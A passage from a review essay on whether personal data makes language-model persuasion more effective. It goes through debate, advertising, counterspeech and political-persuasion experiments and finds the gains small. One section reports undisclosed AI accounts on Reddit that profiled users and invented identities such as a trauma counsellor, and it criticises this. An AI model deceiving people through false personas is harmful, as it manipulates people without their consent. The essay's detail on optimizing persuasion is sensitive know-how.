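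In the first experiment, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, charities with personalized posts received an average of 13.7% of a ten-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant (p = 0.010) and large in relative terms, at about 23%, but it amounts to about a quarter of a cent. Because the posts competed for the same bonus, some of the gain may have come from other charities rather than from people giving more.

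The researchers attribute the second experiment's better result to its human writers. In the first experiment, people trained in behavioural science wrote for many kinds of audiences, while in the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves. The change of writers can't explain any improvement in how GPT-4.5's posts performed, because the researchers reused those posts from the first experiment. They also found no significant difference between human and model writers in how much personalization affected donations. Chance may therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

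False personalization most clearly hurt ratings of persuasiveness. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 4.94 on a seven-point scale, its personalized posts 4.93 and its falsely personalized posts 4.55. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Posts by human writers showed no such drop, perhaps because people tailor their messages less heavily than a model does.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, tested personalized advertisements on Meta's platforms. The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to write advertisements based on articles in *The Guardian*, and chose the best ones for a single article. The advertisements targeted women, men, young adults and older adults in the UK. Some adapted the language to the group, some added themes that might appeal to it, and some emphasized details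 from the article that suited it. The researchers compared these with a generic advertisement and with the picture alone, and counted likes, shares, comments and saves.

No kind of personalization consistently beat the generic text. Among older adults, adapting the language significantly reduced engagement, from 19% with the generic text to 14%. Among women, engagement was higher with adapted language (27%) than with the generic text (21%), but the evidence that women responded differently fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Modest gains remain possible, because each version reached only about 500 to 800 people per group, too few to have a good chance of detecting a difference smaller than six or seven percentage points. In most groups, the picture without any text did about as well as the generic advertisement, which suggests that the text had little effect and that tailoring it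 can't achieve much.

As in the earlier Facebook experiments, Meta's algorithm chose who saw each version, so these differences reflect both the text and the algorithm's choice of audience. El Fraihi and colleagues measured that choice by running advertisements without specifying an audience. With the picture alone, 63% of the people reached were men. Adding text written for women lowered this to 54%. Text written for older adults reduced their share of the audience from 14% to 8%. Personalized text can therefore change who receives a message even when it doesn't make the message more persuasive.

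The researchers also showed the advertisements to 800 people in a survey that didn't involve Meta's algorithm. Men, women and young adults most often found the generic version most appealing, while older adults preferred the one with added themes. But when asked what would appeal to people like them, older adults chose the adapted language, which had reduced engagement in their age group.

People's ratings of a message may also differ from its effect on behaviour when a model replies to abuse. Counterspeech is a reply meant to challenge a toxic comment or calm the commenter. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested replies by Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The model wrote generic replies from the comment alone, and other replies from the comment plus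 the preceding conversation, the commenter's earlier posts or both. About 4,800 people then judged a sample of the replies, including how likely each was to persuade the commenter to be more civil.

In one experiment, 2,444 of these people saw only the comment and the reply, and the reply written using both the conversation and ten earlier posts was significantly more persuasive than the generic one. In the other, 2,353 people also saw the context, and only the reply written using the conversation alone was significantly more persuasive than the generic one. Knowing what the argument was about may therefore have mattered more than knowing the person. Replies that used earlier posts were also about a third longer than generic ones, which may have made them look more thorough.

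Nobody in these experiments was the target of the reply. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel in which the targets did receive it. Replies that a model tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. The model didn't use the post author's personal history, so this isn't a direct test of personalization, but it does show that a tailored reply can do worse than a generic one.

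### When tailoring weakens the argument

A short message has room for only a few points, and tailoring can crowd out the strongest ones. Xu and colleagues found examples of this in three studies with 618 people in China, most of them young graduates. GPT-4 wrote pairs of messages, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it, and readers compared the two. In the first study, the message for people low in openness recommended a smartwatch for its health data, calls and payments. The message for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what the watch could do. Matching the message to the reader's trait had a significant effect in only one of that study's four combinations of trait and product, conscientiousness and flu vaccination.

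The researchers then told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention, and let it vary only the style. Matching now had significant effects in nearly all comparisons, typically of 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations. In a third study, of five more products and activities, 16 of 18 comparisons were significant. Differences in content may therefore have hidden a real preference among readers for messages in a style that suited them. If GPT-4 also dropped good arguments to suit the reader when it personalized messages about China and NATO, that might explain why those messages did worse than generic ones, but no experiment has tested this.

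Some styles also appealed to almost everybody. Readers preferred a music festival advertisement written for extraverts, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the neutral midpoint. They preferred an appeal for disaster relief written for agreeable people by about half a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues call these preferences topic stereotypes, meaning that people expect a festival to sound sociable and a charity to sound kind.

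Topic stereotypes limit what personalization can gain, even when matching has a statistically significant effect. In the third study, people high and low in a trait differed by at most 0.68 standard deviations. If extraverts and introverts differed by that much over the festival, the groups would lie about 0.34 on either side of the overall average preference for the extraverts' advertisement, which was roughly 0.7. Introverts would still prefer that advertisement by about 0.35, so the organizers should send it to everyone without testing personality. Personalization is more likely to help with a product like bottled water, where readers overall had no clear preference and the two groups could favour different versions.

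Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found a similar pattern with one-line phone advertisements by GPT-3.5. Each of 400 people rated one advertisement, written for either open or neurotic people. Open readers rated the advertisement for open people 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other readers, and were also more likely to say they would buy the phone. Neurotic readers liked the advertisement for neurotic people no better than other readers did, and if anything slightly less. An advertisement that plays on people's worries may put them off even if it fits their personality.

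The result for openness could also arise if open people like phone advertisements more, because it compares two kinds of reader of the same advertisement. When participants saw all four advertisements together (two by GPT-3.5 and two by people), 58% chose one of the two written for open people, so one style did well with a broad audience, as with the festival.

In a second study, with 800 people, the AI-generated advertisements used general techniques such as expert endorsement instead of personal data. Participants preferred them to human-made ones by 59% to 41%. The second study also used much newer models and added AI-generated pictures, so this result doesn't show that general techniques beat personalization.

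### Better matching or less mismatch?

Two of these projects included personalized, generic and mismatched messages, which makes it possible to split the apparent advantage of personalization into two parts:

personalized − mismatched = (personalized − generic) + (generic − mismatched)

The first part on the right is the gain from matching, and the second is the harm from a mismatch. The donation figures below come from the second experiment, and the figures for ratings and likes cover only GPT-4.5's posts.

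| Outcome | Personalized − mismatched | Gain from matching | Harm of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinion, in pp (Hackenburg and Margetts) | 1.71 | −1.37 | 3.08 |
| Donations, in % of bonus (*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Rated persuasiveness, 1 to 7 (same experiment) | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Likes minus dislikes, −1 to 1 (same experiment) | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

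For opinions, ratings and likes, all or nearly all of the advantage of matched over mismatched messages came from the harm of mismatching. But for donations, almost all of it came from the benefit of matching.

The difference matters when data about readers is unreliable. If the donation figures are right, a charity could have the wrong profile for most of its readers and still raise slightly more than with generic posts. If the ratings are a better guide, personalized posts would do no better than generic ones even with perfect data, and would do worse whenever the profile was wrong. The researchers who ran the donation experiments advise using generic appeals when the data is doubtful.

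Most of the studies that favour personality matching have no generic message, so they can't separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching. That harm is large where researchers have measured it, and it probably explains a good part of these results too. Matching seems most likely to help when the tailored message keeps the strongest arguments and no single style suits nearly everyone. Even then, it has more often changed how people rate a message than what they think or do. One of two donation experiments and a few studies of ratings found a gain over a good generic message, all with models no newer than GPT-4.5. No experiment here found that a personalized static message moved political opinion significantly further than a generic one.

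## Does knowing the opponent help a model win a live debate?

A live debate gives a model several chances to use what it knows about its opponent and lets it respond to objections, while a static message gives it only one chance. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, a year after the preprint, tested live debates and is the study most often cited as proof that personalization works. In its best-known results, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of agreement by 81.2% and was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Both figures compare GPT-4 with the data to humans without it, so neither measures how much the data added.

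### Ten minutes of debate

The researchers recruited 900 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then matched each participant at random with another participant or with GPT-4, and gave each pair one of 30 topics to debate, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation or whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

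Participants first rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then learned which side they had to argue, which the researchers had also chosen at random. They had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, and the opponent either had or lacked the participant's six attributes, with 150 debates in each of the four conditions. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. Salvi and colleagues published the prompts with their preprint. When GPT-4 had the attributes, its prompt marked political orientation as important and included an instruction to use the information "astutely" without mentioning it. The prompts were otherwise the same, so comparing the two versions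 of GPT-4 is a fair test of what the attributes added.

Even without personal data about its opponent, GPT-4 read the opponent's arguments before writing its rebuttal. But those arguments revealed less about the opponent than an ordinary conversation would, because the opponent might be defending a side they disagreed with.

The researchers converted every rating so that a higher number meant more agreement with the opponent's side. For example, if a participant has to argue for keeping the penny and her agreement falls from 4 to 3, her converted rating rises from 2 to 3, one point towards her opponent.

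### What 81% higher odds means

The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Suppose 100 people debate a human, and 40 of them finish on their opponent's side of the midpoint. Their odds of doing so are 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. If a different opponent raises the odds by 81.2%, the odds ratio is 1.812 and the new odds are 1.21. About 55 people in 100 would then finish on the opponent's side, only 15 more than before. If 10 in 100 had done so at first, the same odds ratio would raise the number to about 17.

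The researchers used a model that applies this idea to the whole five-point scale, which can be divided in four places, for example between 3 and 4. For each kind of opponent, the model estimates a single odds ratio that applies at all four divisions, after adjusting for the participant's starting opinion. Unlike a simple average, it doesn't assume that moving from 1 to 2 is as large a change as moving from 3 to 4.

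The 64.4% figure is the same odds ratio converted to a percentage, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If we paired each debate against GPT-4 that had data on its opponent with a debate between two people, then discarded the pairs in which GPT-4 and the human opponent were equally persuasive, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 64.4% of the remaining pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. If a third of all pairs were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in 43% of all pairs and the human in 24%. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, left out the condition about ties and reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time.

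### Comparing GPT-4 with itself

The table gives the published estimate for each kind of opponent, relative to a human without data. The last column continues the example above, in which 40% of people who debate a human without data finish on the opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in odds (95% confidence interval) | Share finishing on opponent's side in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Human without data | (baseline) | 40% |
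| Human with data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) | 36% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | 45% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) | 55% |

The last two rows show how much personalization adds. GPT-4's odds of success were about 49% higher with the data than without it, an odds ratio of 1.49 (1.812 ÷ 1.219).

The original paper reported an incorrect P value of 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that personalized GPT-4 "strongly outperforms" the non-personalized version. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the P value to 0.07 and gave a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They withdrew the conclusion and wrote that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gives GPT-4 an additional advantage.

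The evidence has changed little, because P values of 0.04 and 0.07 are similarly weak support for a gain, and the estimate still favours personalization. The width of the interval matters more. In the example, 45% of people finish on GPT-4's side when it doesn't have the data, and the interval for when it does runs from 44% to 65%.

The experiment was too small to measure the value of the data precisely. The interval implies that an estimate had to reach about +53% to be statistically significant, and the true gain would have to be about 84% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They could not have detected a gain of less than half a percentage point, the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found in a far larger set of conversations. The study therefore doesn't establish whether personalization helped.

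It also provides little evidence about how the data might have helped. GPT-4's texts with and without the data were very similar in length, emotional tone, readability and use of analytical language. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 had used the data to choose which issues to raise. Counting types of words can't test this, because two arguments about different issues can have the same tone and vocabulary. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4's microtargeted messages mostly kept the generic arguments, but those were single messages, not debates.

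### What the comparison with humans measures

People who debated a human tended to move away from their opponent's position. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report an average change of −0.22 points on the five-point scale for debates between two people without personal data, and +0.14 for debates against GPT-4 with it. Of the 0.36-point gap, 0.22 comes from people in the human debates becoming more favourable to the side they had to argue. The researchers suspect these participants partly persuaded themselves, because they wrote their own case before reading their opponent's.

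A change of 0.14 points on this scale equals 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so GPT-4's advantage over humans looks larger than the amount it moved people's opinions. The experiment had no control group that skipped the debate or argued without an opponent, so it can't show how far opinions would have moved without GPT-4's arguments.

The human opponents were also ordinary participants who, unlike GPT-4, had only a few minutes to write and often had to defend views they didn't hold. GPT-4 with data still did significantly better than the human opponents who agreed with their assigned side, but the interval ran from +6% to +367%. Participants recognized GPT-4 about three times in four, and those who thought they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that an opponent was an AI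 because its arguments were good. Adjusting for these guesses reduced the main estimate only from 81.2% to 70.2%.

The same six attributes did not detectably help human debaters. Their odds of success were 15.7% lower with the data than without it, although chance could easily explain the difference (P = 0.38). They had to read the profile, decide what it implied and write an argument in the same four minutes as everyone else, so the result may show only that they had too little time to use the profile.

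The correction keeps the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The information multiplied GPT-4's odds by 1.49 and the humans' odds by 0.84, a ratio of 1.76. If the two estimates are independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 3.1 for this ratio, so the evidence for this claim is borderline too.

The estimates barely changed between the preprint and the published paper. GPT-4's advantage over humans went from 81.7% to 81.2% with data about the opponent and from 21.3% to 21.9% without it, while the figure for humans with data went from −17.4% to −15.7%. The published paper added only 80 people to the preprint's 820, from the last 40 of the 150 debates involving humans with data. It included no new GPT-4 debates, so it isn't a replication. The mistaken P value of 0.04 was already in the preprint, so it was public for more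 than two years before it was corrected.

### Covert persuasion on ChangeMyView

Participants in these debates knew they were in an experiment and argued about subjects they hadn't chosen. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided both problems by experimenting on people without telling them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used undisclosed AI accounts to reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can award a symbol called a delta to a reply that changes their view.

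The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions, to which they assigned posts at random:

- In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post.
- In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- In the community-style condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

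Another language model guessed the attributes from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the model's instructions, which were to look for clues such as regional slang, mentions of college or retirement, and the forums the person visited. The researchers had no survey answers to check these guesses against.

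The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The generic and personalized replies came from the same mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

The experiment broke the forum's rules, and nobody had consented to it. The moderators objected, in an announcement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), that the accounts had profiled users and posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also said the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission again. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harmful content.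 Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." The university formally warned the lead researcher, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so the only results are in the four-month summary they had shared as a draft.

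### How much the deltas can show

The draft gives the share of comments that won a delta in each condition:

| Condition | Share winning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalization added 1.2 percentage points to the share of successful comments. If the 478 posts analyzed were split evenly among the three conditions, the difference would be about two deltas, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +10 percentage points. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.2 points would take around 16,000 posts in each condition.

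The generic replies also had an advantage over generic political messages. Posters on ChangeMyView explain what they believe and why, so every model had the person's own reasons to respond to. The experiment tested what guessed demographics add to those reasons, and they may well add very little.

The gap between the AI comments and the human ones is much larger, but it's a poor measure of how much better the models argued. The human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however careless, while each AI comment was the best of 16 attempts. A fairer comparison in the draft is with people who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. Both the generic and the personalized replies had a higher success rate than 98% of them.

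Some of that success may have come from lying. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. The released comments aren't marked by condition, so nobody can tell whether such claims were more common in personalized replies. If they were, any benefit of personalization might have come from inventing a speaker the poster would trust, and an honest chatbot couldn't use the poster's data that way.

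A delta is also a crude measure of persuasion. It doesn't record how far an opinion moved, and nobody followed up with the posters later. In an example from the draft, a poster awards a delta to someone who raised factors he had ignored, but he may not have changed his conclusion. *I understand your perspective* (2026), which also analyses ChangeMyView, points out that a poster may award a delta several messages after the argument that changed her mind. People who post there have asked to hear the other side, so they may be unusually willing to reconsider.

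These weaknesses affect generic and personalized replies alike, so they don't obviously favour either. The deleted posts are more worrying. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those later deleted, leaving 478. If people were more likely to delete a post after one kind of reply than another, the remaining posts would no longer give a fair comparison, even though the replies were assigned at random.

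In the Reddit experiment, personalized replies had about 9% higher odds of winning a delta than generic ones, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −39% to +94%. That interval includes both no gain and the 49% increase in odds that Salvi and his colleagues estimated in the debates, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts their result.

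## How does personalization compare with prompting, training and model size?

The debates and the Reddit experiment were too small to detect a modest gain from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough conversations to measure one, and they estimate that personalization adds 0.43 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. In the same experiments, they also varied the model, its training and its instructions, and several of these changes added roughly four to eight times as much as personalization.

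### One design for several causes

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025. The 76,977 participants they report are responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one study. In the first round of Study 1, 13 models argued about ten issues, and in the second, GPT-4o argued about 697 others. Study 2 tested ways of training models to persuade. Study 3 compared GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o.

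The researchers independently randomized each participant's issue, model, persuasion strategy and whether the model received personal data, so they can use every conversation in several comparisons. Suppose 8,000 people talk to a model, half of them to a personalized one, and the eight strategies are spread evenly. The researchers can measure the effect of personalization by comparing the 4,000 personalized conversations with the 4,000 generic ones, because each strategy makes up the same share of both groups. They can then use the same 8,000 conversations to compare the strategies.

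### Three ways to use personal data

The simplest method was to put the data in the prompt. In study 1, this was the participant's starting score and written reasons. Studies 2 and 3 also included nine more facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the starting opinion and how important the issue was to the person.

Study 2 added fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples so that it imitates them. The researchers predicted each study 1 participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics. Leaving out conversations with the weakest models, they kept the quarter after which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. About half of these 9,270 training conversations included personal data. But the study 1 models had been given only opinions and reasons when they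 wrote their replies, so a model could not learn from these examples how to use somebody's age or party.

The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how much each is expected to shift opinion. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from study 1 and cut each one off after the first turn, the second, and so on. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. About half of the conversations came with the person's opinion, reasons and other attributes, so the reward model could learn which replies worked on which people.

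In studies 2 and 3, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one that scored highest. For the Conservative voter whose heating bill has doubled, the candidates might include one reply about insulation grants and another about imported gas. A reward model given her data could score the insulation reply higher if similar people had responded well to similar arguments.

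Hackenburg and colleagues published 11 estimates of the gain from personalization, one for each combination of study, type of model and training. Grouping these by method, and giving more weight to the more precise ones, produces these averages:

| Method | Gain from personalization | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the prompt only | 0.39 pp | 0.14 to 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.02 pp | −0.81 to 0.85 |
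| Reward model, with or without fine-tuning | 0.67 pp | 0.24 to 1.10 |
| All methods | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The reward model may have used the data better than prompting alone, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 11 estimates range from −0.20 to +0.94 pp, about the spread chance would produce if the true gain were 0.43 pp in every case. Some are too imprecise to rule out a larger gain on their own. For example, the interval for commercial models with a reward model in study 2 reaches 2.17 pp.

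Small experiments would usually fail to detect a gain of this size. This helps explain why *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalized AI advice, still calls the evidence mixed on whether personalization makes AI more persuasive.

### What other changes added

The next table compares personalization with the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. "Open models" are Llama models that the researchers themselves trained for conversation. "Commercial models" are those from OpenAI and xAI.

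| Change | Added persuasive effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 pp | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Prompt asking for information instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 pp | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 pp | 0.21 to 1.05 |
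| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 pp | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 pp | −0.17 to 0.69 |

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort and requires no personal data. The information prompt, which has the model concentrate on facts, raised the effect from 8.34 pp with the basic prompt to 10.60 pp, an increase of 27%. If personalization adds its average 0.43 pp to the basic prompt, the result is about 8.8 pp, well below the effect of the information prompt without personalization.

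Training had very uneven results, and fine-tuning had no detectable benefit. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) credits post-training, "including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling", with increases in persuasiveness of up to 51%. That maximum matches the gain from reward modelling in Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in study 2, whose persuasive effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 percentage points. Reward modelling made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

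The way the researchers chose the fine-tuning examples may explain why. People's final opinions vary by about 17 points for reasons unrelated to the quality of the conversation. Suppose the true persuasiveness of conversations has a standard deviation of only 2 points. The quarter of conversations with the best observed results would then be only about 0.3 points more persuasive than average, because most of them would be there by luck, and a model that imitated them perfectly would hardly improve.

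Reward modelling also increased the persuasiveness of commercial models much less than that of open ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. For models used as their developers released them, the published estimates show an average gain of 0.49 pp from personalization, close to the 0.63 pp from reward modelling. Someone using a strong commercial model might therefore gain about as much from personal data as from building a reward model. The conclusion that training matters more than personalization depends on the results for open models and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

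That difference is the largest in the table but the hardest to interpret. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the 3.50 pp to changes in OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not published what it changed, and nothing suggests it was trying to make the model better at politics. Still, the comparison shows that an ordinary product update can change persuasiveness about eight times as much as personalization does.

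The figure for computing power comes from comparing models that also differ in other ways. Effects ranged from 1.24 pp for the smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to nearly 12 pp for the newer GPT-4o. Among open models with the same conversational training, where the comparison is fairest, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 pp. Among models that their developers had trained differently, the estimate was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to +1.85. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although those models probably used about five and twelve times as much computing power, respectively.

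Where computing power ranks also depends on the size of the increase. A tenfold increase adds 1.59 pp, so a doubling adds about 0.48 pp, slightly more than personalization does. For a campaign that already has the data, personalization costs far less than training a larger model.

A persuader can combine these changes. To estimate the combined effect, the researchers trained a machine learning model to predict how persuasive each combination would be, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction without data from that conversation, so that none would be selected because of a lucky outcome. The average effect in these 500 conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all the conditions tested. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.1 pp. If personalization added its usual amount, it accounted for less than 0.5 pp of the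 6.5 pp improvement.

### Eight strategies

The researchers also tested whether some styles of persuasion work better than others. Every model received one of eight prompts, and the table shows each prompt's average effect relative to the basic prompt.

| Strategy | Main instruction | Difference from basic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 pp |
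| Mega | Mix the other six strategies as the conversation requires | +1.37 pp |
| Debate | Give many reasons and rebut objections, like a professional advocate | +1.26 pp |
| Norms | Show that others in the person's community agree | +0.04 pp |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about other people's experiences | −0.02 pp |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the person's own moral values | −0.78 pp |
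| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 pp |

Moral reframing and deep canvassing, the two strategies that depend most on understanding the individual, both did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Both still changed opinions, with deep canvassing shifting them by about 6.8 percentage points (the basic prompt's 8.34 minus 1.53).

Understanding people may still be useful despite these results. The conversations were short, so a model that spent several turns asking questions had less time to argue, and both strategies produced few factual claims. The gap for deep canvassing also varied, from about 0.7 pp in study 2 to 3.5 pp in study 3. Human canvassers have used the method successfully on doorsteps, but Hackenburg and colleagues caution that it may work less well for an AI if people find the AI less empathetic. They used GPT-4o to grade 1,000 conversations and found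 that models generally followed the strategy in their prompt, although no human checked the grades.

The mega prompt is a better test of whether different people need different approaches. It described the other six strategies, with instructions to switch between them according to which was most persuasive. If people differed greatly in which strategy worked on them, and the model could detect this, the mega prompt should have beaten any fixed strategy. Instead, it did about 0.9 pp worse than using the information strategy for everyone, a larger gap than chance alone would usually produce.

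Information was the best strategy in the second round of study 1 and in both later studies, which covered many more issues. In the first round of study 1, debate did better, adding 1.97 pp compared with 1.41 pp for information. Someone choosing one strategy for everyone would have done well to choose information.

### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions again after a month only in study 1, and their published figures cover people who had talked to GPT-4o. The two sets of conversations kept 36% and 42% of their initial effect. A static message kept about half of its effect, which fell from 6.05 to 3.00 pp. Conversation initially had an advantage of nearly 3 pp over the message, but after a month its effect was 3.17 pp, almost the same as the message's.

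The later estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason not to assume that every advantage fades in proportion. After a month, personalization's 0.43 pp advantage might keep 40% of its value, or about 0.17 pp, or it might disappear.

The published follow-up doesn't report personalized and generic conversations separately, and comparing them would have revealed little. With a residual standard deviation of 17 percentage points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.17 points would take about 157,000 people in each group. Nobody has run a persuasion experiment of that size. Tailored arguments may still be more memorable than generic ones and have longer-lasting effects, in which case the immediate gain would understate their value.

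### Could these experiments have missed a larger gain?

The estimate is unlikely to be small just by chance, because the upper limit of the pooled interval is only 0.64 pp. Dropout before the final questions can't explain it either. In study 3, slightly more people dropped out of personalized conversations than generic ones (3.6% against 3.0%). But when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original opinion, the pooled gain barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.41 pp.

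The participants came from Prolific and were not a representative sample of the British public. Weighting them to match the census by age, sex and education did not substantially change the results on model size. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier comparisons in which messages that worked well on paid online samples tended to work well on representative ones. The sample could hide a large gain from personalization only if members of the wider public differed from one another much more than panel members do in which arguments persuade them. That is unlikely, because different groups respond similarly to political advertisements.

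A bigger problem is that participants were paid. They earned their fee after two turns, and although most continued for longer, they had already agreed to take part, whereas a campaign has to persuade people to start a conversation. Suppose 2% of voters respond to a generic invitation and 3% to one that mentions a concern of theirs. The personalized invitation would lead to 50% more conversations and increase the campaign's total effect by about half, even if personalizing the conversations themselves added nothing. These experiments could not have detected that benefit. Tailoring did not consistently increase engagement with the Meta advertisements described earlier.

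Different personal data might also produce a larger gain, but another ordinary demographic fact probably would not, because the models already had something more useful, the person's own explanation of her view. In study 1, where the prompt contained only that explanation and the starting score, the average gain was 0.36 pp. In studies 2 and 3, where the prompt added nine more facts, the average gain was 0.45 pp in models without extra persuasion training. The difference is well within what chance would produce, and the studies used different models, but it offers no sign that ordinary demographic and political data add much. No model received personality profiles, private messages or years of chat history, so the experiments did not test their effect.

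The generic models could also respond to whatever people wrote, so the 0.43 pp measures only the value of having the data in advance.

Alternatively, the data may have been useful but the models used them badly. Most were not trained to tailor arguments. Among models without extra persuasion training, personalization added an average of 0.14 pp for the researchers' own open models and 0.49 pp for models as their developers released them, so ability may matter. This difference could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.9 pp. If it is real, models newer than those of early 2025 may gain more from personal data.

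The reward model had little training data on which replies suited which people. The second round of study 1 supplied about 37 persuasive conversations for each of its 697 issues, and only half of those came with personal data. From so few examples, the reward model could learn that people in general respond to evidence, but hardly which argument about rail funding works best on older Labour voters. A company with millions of conversations and a record of their results could do better. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gain as support for theories in which people differ little in how they respond to messages, but it is equally consistent with larger differences that the models were unable to exploit.

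The reward model could also choose only among replies from the same strategy prompt, so if the prompt asked for stories, it could pick the best story for a person but could not replace it with statistics. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what reward modelling can achieve. The restriction could have limited personalization in particular, since personal data may be most useful for choosing a different strategy for each person. The mega prompt let the persuading model switch strategies and did worse than information alone, but the model had to rely on its own judgement. A reward model that chose among all eight strategies, with and without personal data, would be a stronger test.

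## What made conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

In experiments on conspiracy theories, the model builds its case around what one person believes and why, and in the best-known ones it lowered belief by 12 to 17 points. This could mean that a person's reasons matter far more than they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, where personal data supplied in advance, including people's own reasons, added less than half a point to a model's persuasive effect. The drop in belief could also come from the many facts in the model's replies, which might have persuaded people without any tailoring.

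### Three rounds with a believer

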